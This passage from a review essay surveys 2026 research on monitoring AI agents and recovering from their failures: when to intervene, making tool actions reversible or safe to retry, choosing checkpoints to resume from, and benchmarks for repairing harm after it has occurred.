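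A perfect predictor would interrupt only the runs that were going to fail, but it would still raise the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points, mainly because the repair, undoing the agent's actions, rescues few of those runs. Qwen-3-8B fails 43% of the time, so a gain of 7.7 points means that the repair rescued about 18% of its failures. A better repair would increase the possible gain. Running each task twice and keeping the better result also has a higher possible gain, but it requires a perfect judge and tasks that are harmless to repeat, which excludes sending payments.

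Many errors also need no intervention. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using computers and websites fixed 725 of 1,403 errors unaided. The median recovery took two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks. An alarm raised at every error would therefore interrupt many runs that were about to recover. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that found 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, depending on the agent, but they did not test whether acting on its predictions helps.

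### Predicting whether help will work

Alarms may do better if developers train them to predict the effect of help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restarted ALFWorld agents from saved points and compared carrying on, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Among points with an estimated failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The risk score could not separate these cases, and making its probabilities more accurate would not help, because that leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

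The researchers then kept the same inputs and type of model but trained it to predict how well a handover would turn out. The average loss compared with the best available choice fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 before costs. They also tested a fuller version on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert:

| When to hand over | Runs handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
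| When predicted failure risk is high | 48% | 37% |
| When predicted benefit is high | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

This is good evidence that some monitors have had disappointing results because they predicted the wrong thing. The evidence that monitoring was worthwhile in this test is weaker. After the researchers subtracted penalties for failures, handovers and time, the best controller scored only 0.03 more than quitting every task at the start. Gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the available help was another attempt by the same model.

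### Making more actions reversible

A monitor can only use existing remedies, but designers can add new ones. In the database example, suppose the company's software kept dropped tables in a recycle bin for 30 days. The state in which the backup expires in one hour would then be safe, even if nobody noticed the deletion until the next morning. This change would shrink the unavoidable-failure set without making the agent any better at spotting danger.

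*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) classifies the effects of an agent's tools as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A compensating action offsets an effect without erasing it, as when a shop refunds a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step of a workflow and runs these actions in reverse order if a later step fails. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that designers can use the agent's list of tools to work out how much of a task is reversible before the run begins.

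UndoBench contains the clearest evidence that a design change can help without any prediction. Sah and colleagues tested software agents on 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription. In the main test, the remote system carries out a request but its confirmation never reaches the agent, so an agent that tries again may charge the customer twice. On tasks they had completed when there was no fault, agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered 21% of the time with simple retries. Attaching an identifying key to each request raised this only to 33%, because only some of the servers could use the key to ignore repeats. When all the servers could, agents recovered on 97% of these tasks and never duplicated an effect.

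This change makes it safe to repeat a payment request, though it does not make the payment reversible. But when a fault interrupted a change halfway through, both simple retries and keys failed every time on the four workflows tested. An agent that checked the remote system before retrying recovered in 26% of cases, all in one workflow where it could see and complete the half-finished change.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets software agents return to an earlier point in their own run. The system saves the agent's files and context before each decision by the model. When the agent chooses to rewind, the system restores both and adds a note about what went wrong. In one run, the agent used a wrong setting that overwrote six deliberately damaged test files it had been told to preserve. It used the rewind tool to restore them and completed the task. Another agent made the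 same mistake without the tool and never recovered the original files.

On 82 engineering assignments, rewinding raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. Starting from the same 50 failed states, agents with the rewind tool recovered 30% of the time, compared with 8% for agents that carried on. A filter that reviewed each action for safety did not help consistently and made GPT-5.4 much worse. Restoring the context without the files lowered success to 43.9%, below the rate without rewinding, probably because the agent's account of its work no longer matched the files.

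These assignments suit rewinding because they include many operations that ordinary tools cannot undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. A checker also helped the agents notice their mistakes by naming the first unmet requirement after each failed submission. The system cannot undo anything outside the agent's folder, such as a network request.

Few systems offer this kind of recovery. Of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), only 27 include any rollback mechanism, and even fewer can undo effects outside the system, such as payments.

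### Choosing where to resume

Backups create a further problem because a saved state may contain the mistake. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A holds an approved version, and the later checkpoint B holds an edit that failed a required check. If a tool then crashes, software that restores the newest checkpoint will resume from B. Zhang and Liu argue that the system should resume only from a state that current evidence supports, and only with an action that the rules permit from that state. If no such state and action exist, it should stop or ask a person.

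The researchers tested this rule on 20 pairs of file-editing runs with model-written documents. Software that restored the newest version chose the rejected one every time, while software that followed the rule always chose the approved one. All 40 final files passed the check because the model repaired the rejected versions, so testing only the finished document would have missed every bad choice. The 20–0 result follows from how they built the test, so it does not show that the rule improves an agent's work.

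Another experiment varied the conditions at the moment of failure. In some cases, the evidence supporting the checkpoint had expired. In others, the checkpoint was still sound, but an earlier request might already have changed an outside system, so a retry could repeat the change. The software made the required decision in all 36 runs, continuing in 12 and refusing in 24. However, people had supplied the facts and the rules. In practice, it may be much harder to establish whether an approval still applies or a request went through.

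### Repairing harm afterwards

Some harm will happen despite backups and alarms. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce BackBench, a set of 50 scenarios that test how well software agents clean up after harm has occurred. The scenarios cover five types of harm: lost access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. In one, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. A good response is to delete the message, check who still has access, share the file in the right channel and tell the people affected.

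The researchers collected 1,130 comparisons of written plans to learn what people value in a recovery. People generally preferred quick, targeted repairs to thorough ones. The researchers used the comparisons to train a small model that chooses among ten plans written by the agent. On a chess-style rating scale, this model scored 120 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone. A general-purpose model that chose plans using a written list of criteria scored 75 points above Claude. At those ratings, people would prefer the trained model's recoveries to Claude's about 67% of the time, and the general-purpose model's about 61% of the time.

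These ratings show which recovery people preferred but don't measure how much harm it undid. People also did not agree closely on which plans were better (a kappa of 0.15). The agent is told that harm has occurred, so BackBench does not test whether it would notice. In the chat example, deleting the message does not remove copies of the file that people have already made.

### Better alarms or more ways back?

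The objection that detection adds little is well supported where failures do little harm and the available repairs are weak. RESCUE's robots lost only time when they failed, and the critic's usual remedy was to undo one action. In Dokme and colleagues' SecondChance experiments, telling agents that they had made an error barely raised the share of errors they corrected. But none of these studies measured how much a warning helps when it comes just before a large irreversible loss and someone can block the action.

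UndoBench supports the argument that designers can do more by making actions reversible or safe to repeat. But false alarms can still do harm when actions are reversible. Vasudev and colleagues' rollback restored the environment, but agents still abandoned correct answers. AgentRewind may have worked better partly because agents chose when to go back and usually had a failed check as their reason. Learned fallback policies, such as ReGuard's, are another way to respond more effectively to an alarm.

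Reversible harm still has to be detected. Someone must notice the deleted tables before the recycle bin empties, although they have 30 days instead of one hour. Extra copies can also create risks, since a backup of customer records is another thing an attacker could steal. Li and colleagues also warn that the ability to repair harm could weaken the incentive to prevent it.

Some effects cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that developers declare how reversible each tool call is, and it explicitly addresses disclosure. Deleting a sent email from the agent's outbox does not make the recipient forget its contents. For such actions, the check has to come before the agent acts, and a false alarm that delays an email by a few minutes may be worth accepting.
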